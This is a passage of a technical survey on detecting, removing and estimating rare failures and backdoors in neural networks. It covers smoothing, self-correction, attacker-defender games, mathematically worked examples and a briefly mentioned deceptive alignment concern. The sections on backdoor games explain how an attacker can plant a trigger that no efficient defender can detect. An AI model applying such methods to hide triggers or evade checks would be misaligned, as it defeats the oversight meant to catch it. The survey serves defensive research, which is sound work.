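| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 50 min | 46.4% / 33.3% | 90 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 10 min | 58.0% / 55.7% | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 17 min | 38.0% / 40.5% | 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 3 min | 57.1% / 63.3% | 3 min |

On TaxiNet, nine out of ten circuits that had passed the sampled test failed on some nearby input. The provable circuits were only slightly larger (about 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10), so they were almost as easy to read. They took much longer to find than the sampled circuits, which took less than half a second each.

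This kind of guarantee lets us extend a safety claim from the circuit to the model, which a low average error does not. If the circuit's output stays outside the unsafe range by more than the tolerance on every input in the region, the model's output is also safe on all of those inputs. The main limitation is that the region consists of neighborhoods of chosen images, and the proof does not cover inputs outside them.

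Some certificates for circuits do not guarantee the circuit's behavior on every input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a search method will find the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset, but it does not bound the circuit's error on a new input. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) certifies how many attention heads a language model needs for a task, counting a set of heads as sufficient if it reaches a score such as 90%. Each certificate has a 5% error level, and a set of heads that scores 90% can still fail on some inputs.

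### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

A proof can cover every input without checking each one if it uses knowledge of how the model works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers. Each had one layer with one attention head and had learned to pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

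Each model's attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much of the explanation they use. A computer runs each strategy on a model's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

| Strategy | Proven accuracy | Operations needed |
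|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | about 2 million |
| Simplify one matrix, with a crude bound on the error | 0.0003% | about 2 million |

The second strategy requires four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on a proof that the model handles a sequence correctly whenever it handles certain simpler sequences correctly.

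When a proof leaves something unexplained, as in the later rows, it must use the worst possible value for the unexplained part, and these worst cases add up. If the output is a sum of two parts that depend on the same number, bounding each part separately may assume different values of that number in the two parts, the same mistake as in the interval arithmetic for 2|x| − 1. One refinement moves the shared dependence into a single part before taking bounds, which raises the proven accuracy in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

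Some errors have no known structure that a proof can exploit. The attention pattern depends on a product of several matrices, and simplifying the whole product causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the proof useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice. Errors are easier to control when combining polynomial approximations. Bun and Thaler describe a theorem of Sherstov that combines approximations of an outer function and its inner functions into an approximation of the composite, whose degree is at most a constant times the product of the outer and inner degrees. The outer polynomial must first be made tolerant of small errors in its inputs, which Sherstov shows can be done with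 little increase in degree.

These proofs use worst-case reasoning, but the accuracy they establish is an average over uniformly random sequences. A proven accuracy of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 sequences without a guarantee, more than enough for a trigger. The strategy does have one advantage over an L2 bound, because it checks particular groups of sequences and counts the rest as wrong. The 95.3% therefore consists of identifiable sequences on which the model is certain to be right, and a tester could examine the others.

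Later work used the method mainly to evaluate explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a test for any causal account of a model's parts, since a good account should yield a tight bound from a short proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. For the models the researchers understood, the bounds were tight and much faster to obtain than by brute force. They claimed to understand only about half of the models, and they discovered this gap when they could not prove anything useful about the others.

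People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a specific model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to applying them to larger models, and outlines how a proof could in principle be built from a crosscoder (a type of learned feature dictionary). The error term comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the bound is weakest where features interact, which is also where a trigger made of many conditions would be.

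### Harm needs a formal definition

Even with faster verifiers and better explanations, a proof would need a mathematical statement of what must not happen. This is easy for an image classifier, since "the label changes" is a condition on a few output numbers. Gross and colleagues could use accuracy because everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest. We can't write such a statement for harmful text, because no formula separates it from harmless text.

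A developer could define harm with a second network, a classifier, and try to prove that it never flags the model's output. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, a model that produces that harm on every input could still satisfy the theorem. The verifier would also have to handle both networks together, which makes the bounds looser.

Narrow properties are more promising. A program can check that "the agent never issues a command to delete files outside this folder", at least if the list of commands is complete. The set of inputs must also be defined. For a language model, the natural set is all prompts up to some length, since a neighborhood of one prompt is rarely of interest. For 1,000 tokens, that means the 10^5000 possibilities counted earlier. The circuit experiments used standard image-benchmark networks, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* says that current verification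 techniques remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

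## Can rare failures be removed or flagged without being found first?

A developer may be able to prevent a rare failure from doing harm even when neither a proof nor random testing can find it. They could average the system's output over altered copies of the input, rebuild the system from its behavior on common inputs, or decline suspicious inputs.

### Averaging over random flips

Suppose a system makes many copies of its input x, flips each bit of each copy independently with a small probability δ, and outputs the average of f over the copies. This is smoothing, and mathematicians call the step from f to its average the noise operator. The copies are the noisy copies from the earlier proof about rare events, with ρ = 1 − 2δ. Each term again shrinks by a factor ρ for every bit in it, which gives

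smoothed f(x) = Σ ρ^|S| · c(S) · x(S).

Smoothing reduces high-degree terms much more than low-degree ones. When an input contains the 20-bit trigger, a copy keeps the trigger only if none of its 20 bits flips, which has probability (1 − δ)^20. The smoothed output for that input is 1 − 2(1 − δ)^20.

| Flip chance per bit | Factor on degree-3 terms | Factor on degree-20 terms | Chance the trigger stays intact | Smoothed output on the trigger |
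|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.21 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.36 | +0.28 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.12 | +0.76 |

If the system acts on the sign of the average, it is safe on the trigger when the flip chance is above about 3.4%, so 10% is enough but 2.5% is too low. A majority vote over 101 copies can replace the exact average. With a 10% flip chance, the vote gives the unsafe output on the trigger less than once in a trillion tries.

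Smoothing removes a failure triggered by 20 specific bits without anyone having to know which bits they are. But smoothing with a 10% chance of flipping each bit removes every rule that requires seven or more conditions to hold together, because 0.9^7 is below one half. That includes a refusal that applies only when seven conditions hold.

For rare failures of other shapes, the hypercontractive inequality from an earlier section gives a weaker guarantee. If a system is unsafe on one in a million inputs, a random unsafe input has at most a 22% chance of remaining unsafe after 10% of its bits are randomly flipped. Smoothing therefore makes the output safe on at least 57% of the unsafe inputs, but the rest can stay unsafe. For example, a system might misbehave once slightly more than 1,100 of 2,000 conditions hold. If all 2,000 hold, about 1,800 still hold after the flips, so the smoothed system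 is still unsafe on that input.

### Masking instead of flipping

A system can randomly hide some of the words or image patches in an input, even though they have no natural opposite to flip to. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, study this kind of smoothing for explanations that select the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction. Such explanations can be fragile. In one example, a vision model shown only the selected patches of a photograph predicts a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to a coral reef.

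The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r randomly chosen parts of the input are added to the explanation. It can be estimated by sampling additions and counting how often the prediction changes. With 150 samples, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% confidence, for any model and any input length.

If none of the samples changes the prediction, Jin and colleagues treat this as a certificate of "hard" stability. Strictly, hard stability means that no addition of up to r parts changes the prediction, and sampling can't show that. Even if 150 samples all leave the prediction unchanged, the share of exceptions could be as high as 1.5% (again at 90% confidence). An image in their experiments has 196 patches, and the explanation contains 49 of them, so there are 529,544 ways to add up to three more. At that rate, about 8,000 of them could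 change the prediction.

We can write the model's output as a sum of terms that each equal 1 when every part in some group is visible and 0 otherwise. Masking that keeps each part with probability λ multiplies the term for a group of k parts by λ^k. Fourier terms behave less simply, because masking also moves some of each coefficient to smaller groups. A trigger that requires 20 particular words is a single term, so keeping each word with probability 0.9 leaves it intact 12% of the time, the same as if each word had a 10% chance of being flipped.

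The paper's main theorem shows that smoothing a model lowers an upper bound on its instability rate by at least a factor of λ. The printed proof omits interactions between the added parts and those already in the explanation. Including these interactions raises the bound, but smoothing shrinks them by at least the same factor, so the result still holds. The theorem does not guarantee that smoothing makes every explanation more stable, because it only lowers an upper bound.

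Experiments on three image models and the language model RoBERTa mostly agreed with the theory. Mild smoothing, which keeps at least half of the parts, generally improved stability with little loss of accuracy. The gains were largest in two older image networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50.

An earlier method by Xue, Alur and Wong covers every small addition. Adding one part can affect only the masked copies that keep it, so the smoothed probability of any class changes by at most λ. If the most likely class leads the next by m, no addition of fewer than m/(2λ) parts can change the prediction. Since m is at most 1, keeping a quarter of the parts gives a guarantee for at most two additions, and smoothing that heavily reduces accuracy considerably. Jin and colleagues obtain useful stability rates for much larger additions, but acknowledge that a statistical certificate may not be enough when the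 stakes are high and someone is looking for the exceptions.

### Why a malicious developer can defeat smoothing

Smoothing works only if the model is right on most inputs near the given one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious developer can violate this condition by corrupting the output on all the nearby inputs too, which barely changes the model's average accuracy.

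For example, a system with 1,000 input bits could be unsafe on every input within 150 bit flips of one chosen input. These inputs make up less than 10^(−117) of all inputs. Flipping each bit of the chosen input with 10% probability changes about 100 bits, so nearly every noisy copy is still unsafe.

Their example of such a developer is a company that sells a tax authority a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but it approves any return that includes a secret change to how the taxpayer's address is written, such as "E 64th St." for "East 64th Street". The company can then sell the secret. Such a hidden behavior is called a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

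### Self-correction

Goldwasser and colleagues remove backdoors by querying the model at inputs spread over the whole input space, instead of near the input being evaluated. The idea comes from 1980s work on program self-correction, which turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is reliable on all of them.

In the simplest case, the correct answer is the product of some unknown group S of bits, and the supplied model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. To evaluate x, pick a random input u and multiply it by x, bit by bit, to get a third input v. Then

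x(S) = u(S) · v(S),

so multiplying the model's outputs at u and v gives the right answer whenever both outputs are right. Each of u and v, taken alone, is uniformly random whatever x is. The chance that either output is wrong is therefore at most 2ε, and a majority vote over many choices of u makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who chooses x still has no control over the inputs at which the defender queries the model.

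Most functions of interest are not single products. The main result for yes/no inputs covers τ-heavy functions, in which every Fourier coefficient is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Three-bit majority is ½-heavy. As shown earlier, the coefficients of a function with outputs +1 and −1 and exact degree at most k are multiples of 2^(1−k), so every such function is 2^(1−k)-heavy.

For yes/no labels, the theorem makes these assumptions:

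- Inputs are uniformly random.
- Some τ-heavy function with outputs +1 and −1 disagrees with the true labels on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs, where ε₀ is at most (τ/12)².
- The supplied model also disagrees with the true labels on at most a fraction ε₀.
- The defender can query the model and has some random examples with labels from a trusted source.

The defender then takes three steps:

1. Search the supplied model for large Fourier coefficients. The search must return every term whose coefficient is at least 2τ/3 in size and none whose coefficient is below τ/2.
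2. Discard the model's own coefficients. Estimate each coefficient on the list afresh, by averaging the true label times x(S) over the trusted examples.
3. Output the sign of the resulting polynomial.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can do the search in step 1 without going through all 2ⁿ coefficients. It divides the subsets into those that contain the first bit and those that don't, and uses queries to estimate the total weight of each group. It drops any group too light to contain a large coefficient, splits the others by the second bit, and so on for the remaining bits. By Parseval's identity, at most about 4/τ² groups can remain at any stage.

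The theorem guarantees that the new function's error rate is at most a level the defender chooses, provided this level is above 4ε₀. It also guarantees that the outcome is statistically almost identical whichever model the developer supplied.

### Why no detection is needed

The supplied model affects the result only through the list of terms, and the developer can't alter the list. The model and the heavy function each disagree with the true labels on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs, so they disagree with each other on at most 2ε₀. As shown earlier, reversing a function's output on a fraction α of inputs changes each coefficient by at most 2α. Each coefficient of the model is therefore within 4ε₀ of the heavy function's, and 4ε₀ is less than τ/3.

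Any coefficient that is at least τ in the heavy function is then at least 2τ/3 in the model, and any coefficient that is zero in the heavy function is at most τ/3 in the model. So the search finds exactly the heavy function's terms, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

For yes/no functions, the condition on ε₀ seems much stricter than necessary, since the argument just given works for any ε₀ up to τ/12. The square in the condition comes from a version of the theorem for outputs anywhere between −1 and +1, where a developer with a larger error allowance could delete a whole term from the model. If the true function has degree 10, the stated condition allows a backdoor on one input in 38 million, while the argument above allows one on about one input in 6,000.

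For example, suppose the true labels follow plain majority and the supplied model is the earlier majority vote with an override, which outputs −1 whenever the 20 named bits all hold. The model has four coefficients close to ½ in size and millions below one millionth, and the search returns only the four large terms.

About 510 trusted examples are enough to estimate all four coefficients to within ¼, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The polynomial's total error is then below 1 on every input, so its sign equals the majority vote everywhere, including on the trigger. The guarantee holds on every input because the true function has no tail, as with the exact low-degree functions discussed earlier.

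A defender with trusted examples could instead ignore the supplied model and train a new one, but querying the supplied model can make the search for the right terms much faster. For functions of n bits with degree up to log₂ n, the repair takes polynomial time. The best known general learner from random examples takes time about n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learner from random examples exists.

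This advantage depends on the uniform inputs and the structure of the true function. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the labels follow no pattern, repairing a model takes about as much data as training a new one.

They also give a method for real-valued inputs when the true labels are close to a linear function. To get an answer at a chosen point, the defender queries the model at random points on lines through the chosen point, extrapolates from pairs of points on the same line, and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. But extrapolation magnifies small errors, so the model must be about 20n times as precise at nearly all points as the method's answer at the chosen point.

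### The price of removing what is rare

The method can also remove a safeguard while meeting its accuracy guarantee. Suppose the true labels in the majority example are −1 when the 20 conditions hold, because the system should refuse such requests. The override is then correct behavior instead of a backdoor. Plain majority still matches the labels on all but one input in two million, so the theorem applies and the defender ends up with plain majority.

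Two different τ-heavy functions cannot differ only on rare inputs. By Parseval's identity, a τ-heavy function with outputs +1 and −1 has at most 1/τ² nonzero coefficients, so the difference between two such functions has at most 2/τ². The uncertainty principle then implies that two different ones disagree on at least a fraction τ²/2 of inputs, which is one in eight for τ = ½. At most one τ-heavy function can therefore be very close to the labels. The method returns that function, which leaves out rare exceptions whether they were harmful or protective.

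The security definition allows this because it requires labels to be accurate on average and not to depend on the backdoor, but does not require the true label at any particular input. A developer could add a known safeguard back as a separate rule.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. The prompts a language model receives are far from uniformly distributed, and no one has shown that good behavior on them is close to a heavy function.

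### A game between an attacker and a defender

A defender could flag inputs that seem to set off a trigger instead of repairing the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of yes/no functions, such as decision trees of a certain size, and the attacker also knows the defender's strategy.

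1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh random input or f* and x*. The defender sees the full description of the function and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

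The defender can win half the time by guessing. Whether it can do much better depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which functions in the class can produce all 2^d patterns of outputs on some set of d inputs. It is 1,000 for rules of the form "unsafe when all of these conditions hold", where the conditions can be any selection from a list of 1,000.

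With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − c·d·ε, where d is the VC dimension and c is a constant. So detection is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by relearning the function from a small sample. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the supplied function, and uses them to predict the output at the suspicious input. Even if the supplied function is f*, the sample has at least an 80% chance of missing every input where f* differs from f, in which case the defender is effectively predicting f's output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the supplied function's output.

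Suppose the original system in the 1,000-condition class is always safe, and the backdoored one is unsafe on the 20-bit trigger. Each sample has about 200,000 inputs and will probably contain no trigger, so a learner would usually predict "safe". The supplied function outputs "unsafe" on the trigger, and the defender flags the mismatch. According to the proof, a defender facing this class with an ε of one in a million loses at most about 1.5% of games.

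A neural network with a billion weights can have a VC dimension in the billions, so the theorem's guarantee would be useful only for backdoors that affect far less than one input in a billion. Very rare backdoors, which random tests are least likely to find, are the easiest to catch in this game.

The general strategy is also slow, because its learner takes exponential time. But if a class has an efficient learning algorithm, using that algorithm instead makes the defense efficient too.

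### A quick test for decision trees

For decision trees under uniform inputs, Christiano and colleagues have a defense that requires no learning. The defender evaluates the tree on the input and raises an alarm if the tree reads too many bits before reaching a leaf.

Suppose the original tree reads a bits on the trigger and the backdoored tree reads b. Any input that agrees with the trigger on all those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. Such inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. If the trees disagree on at most a fraction ε, then a + b must be at least log₂(1/ε), so at least one of the two paths is long.

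A random trigger is unlikely to have a long path in the original tree, so the long path is probably in the backdoored tree. If each tree has a thousand leaves and the alarm goes off for paths of 17 bits or more, a random input causes a false alarm with probability at most 0.8%. If the backdoor affects at most one input in 2^34 (about 17 billion), the defender misses a random trigger less than 0.4% of the time.

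Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function computes its output, but it is hard to extend. For a logical formula, one could check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs, but they describe a formula, found by Thomas Read, that defeats this check. The formula differs from a simple two-bit AND only when the last bit is off and all the others are on. On random inputs, every gate in it receives each possible combination at least one time in eight, so none of the steps in the long series that produces the backdoor is unusual.

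### Circuits that hide their triggers

General circuits can hide a backdoor from any efficient defender, given two cryptographic assumptions. One is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists. This is a program that rewrites circuits so that two circuits with the same behavior become impossible to tell apart in any reasonable time. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The proof then changes it in two steps:

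- Replace the key with one that works everywhere except at the trigger, and write the correct output for the trigger directly into the program. The program behaves exactly as before, so obfuscation hides the change.
- Reverse the output written into the program. To anyone who has only the new key, the correct output at the trigger looks like a coin flip, so the reversed output looks just as plausible.

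The final program differs from the original on a single input, and no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because circuits of limited size have limited VC dimension. The circuit's description contains the information a defender needs, but an efficient defender can't extract it.

This construction is very unlikely to arise in ordinary training. The worry for AI safety is that trained networks may be hard to interpret in a looser sense, with a similar effect.

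### Who chooses the trigger?

The attacker is stronger in some ways in the first setting below and stronger in others in the second.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the true function and input distribution | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to protect | The attacker | Chance |
| Defender's access to the model | Queries only | Full description |
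| Trusted labels | Needed for the heavy-function method | None |
| Defender's goal | A label that is accurate on average and independent of the backdoor | The original function's exact output at that input |

Both settings limit the attacker, because defense would otherwise be impossible. Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, f could output 1 at the trigger and f* could output 1 at some other random input. The defender would then get an output of 0 from f* at the trigger, and almost always get 0 from f at a random input. The two cases would look alike, even though this class of functions has a VC dimension of only 1.

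An attacker who has planted a trigger and can send any prompt is closer to the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues. Neither setting fits a failure that arises on its own during training. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in one such failure, deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects cues that it is in training and doesn't otherwise. The architecture and training data determine the trigger in that case, rather than chance, so a defense that relearns the function might reproduce the problem.

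For this reason, they have more hope for mechanistic defenses, which might find the mechanism a model uses to detect that it is in training. A developer also has the advantage of access to the whole training process, which the game leaves out. In the circuit construction, the original secret key would immediately expose the trigger.

### Declining unfamiliar inputs

A system can also abstain whenever an input looks unlike its training data, without examining the model. The distribution-shift filters described earlier do this by comparing a whole set of test inputs with the training set. A rule that judges each input alone has less information. When inputs are uniformly distributed, all patterns of the 20 named bits are equally likely, so the trigger looks no more unusual than any other pattern.

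Abstention is more promising when features are sparse. Suppose the model has 1,000 features like those in the earlier example, where the failure needs 20 independent features at once, each active on 1% of inputs. An ordinary input has about ten active features, while one that triggers the failure has about 30. A rule that declines any input with more than 22 active features would catch 99.7% of triggering inputs and decline only about 0.03% of ordinary ones.

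At 1.2 billion requests a week, the rule would still decline more than 300,000 ordinary requests. If features tend to occur together, it would decline long or complicated requests far more often, unless the developer raised the limit and let more triggers through.

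## Can the probability of a rare failure be estimated without seeing one?

Smoothing, repair and abstention can reduce rare failures, but they don't measure how common the remaining ones are. A test on m random inputs that finds no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/m. To estimate much smaller probabilities, researchers use the model's gradients, internal activations or weights, which provide information that pass-or-fail results leave out. The task involves a model, a distribution of inputs and a yes/no property of the output.

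### Making the rare output common

In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare failures on transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. They used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, in which each position is independent of the others. For each distribution they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running the models on about four billion random inputs. Each method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain random sampling would usually miss even the most common targets.

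Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution Q, under which the rare output is common, and corrects for the change. If P is the original distribution, then

probability under P = average under Q of [P(x)/Q(x)] · (1 if x gives the rare output, 0 otherwise).

For the 20-bit trigger, we could draw inputs in which each named condition holds 95% of the time instead of 50%. The trigger then appears in 36% of inputs, and we weight each appearance by (0.50/0.95)^20, or 2.7 millionths. With 1,000 such inputs, the estimate has a standard error of about 4% of the true probability. Plain sampling would need nearly 600 million inputs to be as accurate.

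This example assumes that we know which conditions to make more common. Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients to search for them. The gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the target token's logit (the score the model gives that token). One method samples the token at each position independently, raising the probability of tokens that tend to increase the logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favoring those with a high logit, so it can capture interactions between tokens.

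Gradients don't help a search if the output is flat almost everywhere. In the earlier example of a neuron that outputs the larger of 0 and t − 19, where t is the number of conditions that hold, the gradient is zero whenever t is below 19. This is true for all but 21 of the 1,048,576 patterns, so the gradient would rarely indicate which direction to search in.

### Recombining activations

Activation extrapolation needs no example of the rare output. It fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output.

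Wu and Hilton's main version is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It splits each final-layer activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing everything else. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so n real activations give n² synthetic ones. It uses sorting to count those that produce the target without checking every pair.

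The 20-bit trigger shows why this can work. Among 10,000 random inputs, about ten satisfy the first ten conditions and about ten satisfy the last ten, but probably none satisfies all 20. Pairing every first half with every second half gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 are triggers. This gives the correct probability of about one in a million. The method assumes that the two halves are independent. If the two halves of the trigger never occurred together in real inputs, the true probability would be zero, but the estimate would still be one in a million.

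In the experiments, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD. QLD beat a simpler method that fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and that simpler method did barely better than the best constant guess. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the gradient method with independent positions did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones.

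The Center remains more interested in activation extrapolation, because finding a failing input may be infeasible. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash (a scrambled 256-bit code) of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how likely that hash is. Training a model to lower an activation-based estimate could also, in principle, reduce failures that nobody has found. Training it to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the failures found, which misses those the search can't find.

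### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

An estimate of zero is very accurate in absolute terms when the truth is one in a billion, but it is useless to someone deciding whether a system is safe. Wu and Hilton therefore scored relative error with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, this is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

(The Center's post inverts the ratio. Only the version here is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest best guess minimizes the expected loss.) The loss is infinite when the estimate p is zero, which happened often. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first transforming each method's estimates to ap^c + b, with constants chosen to minimize the loss.

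Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that choosing these constants requires the true probabilities. In real use nobody would have them, since they are what the method is supposed to estimate. Their alternative changes the score instead of the estimates. The penalty is the area between q and p under the curve

|t − q| / (t + ε)^α,

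where a small positive ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets the relative cost of estimates that are too low or too high. The table gives the penalties with ε = 0, rescaled so that they don't depend on q.

| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.41 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | infinite |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 | infinite |

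Squared error penalizes an estimate of zero far less than one that is ten times too high, so a method that never finds a failure can score well.

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones:

1. Record final-layer activations on ordinary inputs, rescale them to make them uncorrelated, and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate.
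2. Take a population of activations and score each one by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
3. Set a threshold, discard the activations below it, and copy the rest. Move the copies around at random, in a way that respects the fitted distribution and never drops below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round.

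For the 20-bit trigger, one could score inputs by the number of conditions that hold and set thresholds of 12, 15, 17, 18, 19 and 20. Successive rounds would keep about 25%, 8%, 6%, 16%, 10% and 5% of their current population. These fractions multiply to about one in a million, although no round requires an event rarer than one in 21.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the importance-sampling methods frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens when used without the fitted formula. The ranking of methods depended on the score. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than GA-AMLS, because QLD tends to estimate too high and this score mainly penalizes estimates that are too low. A developer who would rather have false alarms than missed dangers might therefore prefer QLD, even though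 it is less accurate.

Both methods give only rough estimates. The tested methods' errors vary from token to token by 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. The smallest "true" probabilities are also uncertain, because one in a billion corresponds to only about four occurrences in the reference sample. GA-AMLS may count activations that no text could produce, and its fitted distribution ignores remaining dependence between coordinates. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

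### Estimating harmful answers

A single token is a poor model of harm, since a developer could block it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study whole answers instead. They keep the prompt fixed, and the randomness comes from the model, which can answer differently each time.

Angell and colleagues make harmful answers common with activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They sample answers from the steered model, a judge marks the harmful ones, and importance weights correct for how much more likely the steered model was than the original to write each answer. If the steering is too strong, the model may produce many harmful answers, but in wording the original would almost never use. Most answers would then have negligible weight, and a few would dominate the estimate. Angell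 and colleagues therefore adjust the steered model to stay closer to the original, and use a subset of prompts to choose one version for all the estimates.

According to Papernotes, a site that summarizes research papers, the method estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Plain sampling needs about a million answers to estimate such a probability to within 10%, so the method would need between 50,000 and 100,000.

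*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, 2026) reports a much larger gain, a factor of 10^8 over direct sampling, using random-walk methods from statistical physics. The two factors aren't directly comparable, because the possible gain grows as the event becomes rarer. Both methods work by finding examples of the rare behavior, so neither helps when they are too hard to find.

### An estimate from the weights alone

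In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) go further and estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Each layer has n neurons, the weights are random, and the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network.

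The algorithm describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants, starting with those of the input and updating them layer by layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order are the variances and covariances, and the third-order measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

Multiplying by a weight matrix changes cumulants in a simple, exact way. The nonlinear step is harder, and the algorithm handles it with Hermite expansions, the counterpart of Fourier expansions for Gaussian inputs. The first few Hermite polynomials are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Under a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages to zero, just as for products of bits. The connection is quite direct. If z is the sum of n random signs divided by √n, then

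z² − 1 = (2/n) · (the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs of bits),

so the second Hermite polynomial collects the degree-2 Fourier terms. Cutting off a Hermite expansion also gives the best low-degree approximation in mean square.

Suppose two neurons receive Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, and each outputs the larger of 0 and its input. The covariance of their outputs is then

c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms.

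In a random network with 256 neurons per layer, c is typically about 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so dropping the second changes the result very little. But setting c = 1 in the same formula gives a single neuron's variance, which is 0.34, and the first term alone gives only 0.25. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When they removed this refinement and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the network became wider.

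With both refinements, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K. For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version needs about n times less computation than sampling if the target error is small enough. In tests at width 256, it was around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

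To test rare events, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* replaces the network's last nonlinear step with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. The estimate took about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples. Sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability p is below 1/N, because its mean squared error is about p/N, while the guess's is p². The paper reports that its estimator's relative error was sometimes under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about two in a million. The estimator was more accurate than the alternatives until p was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

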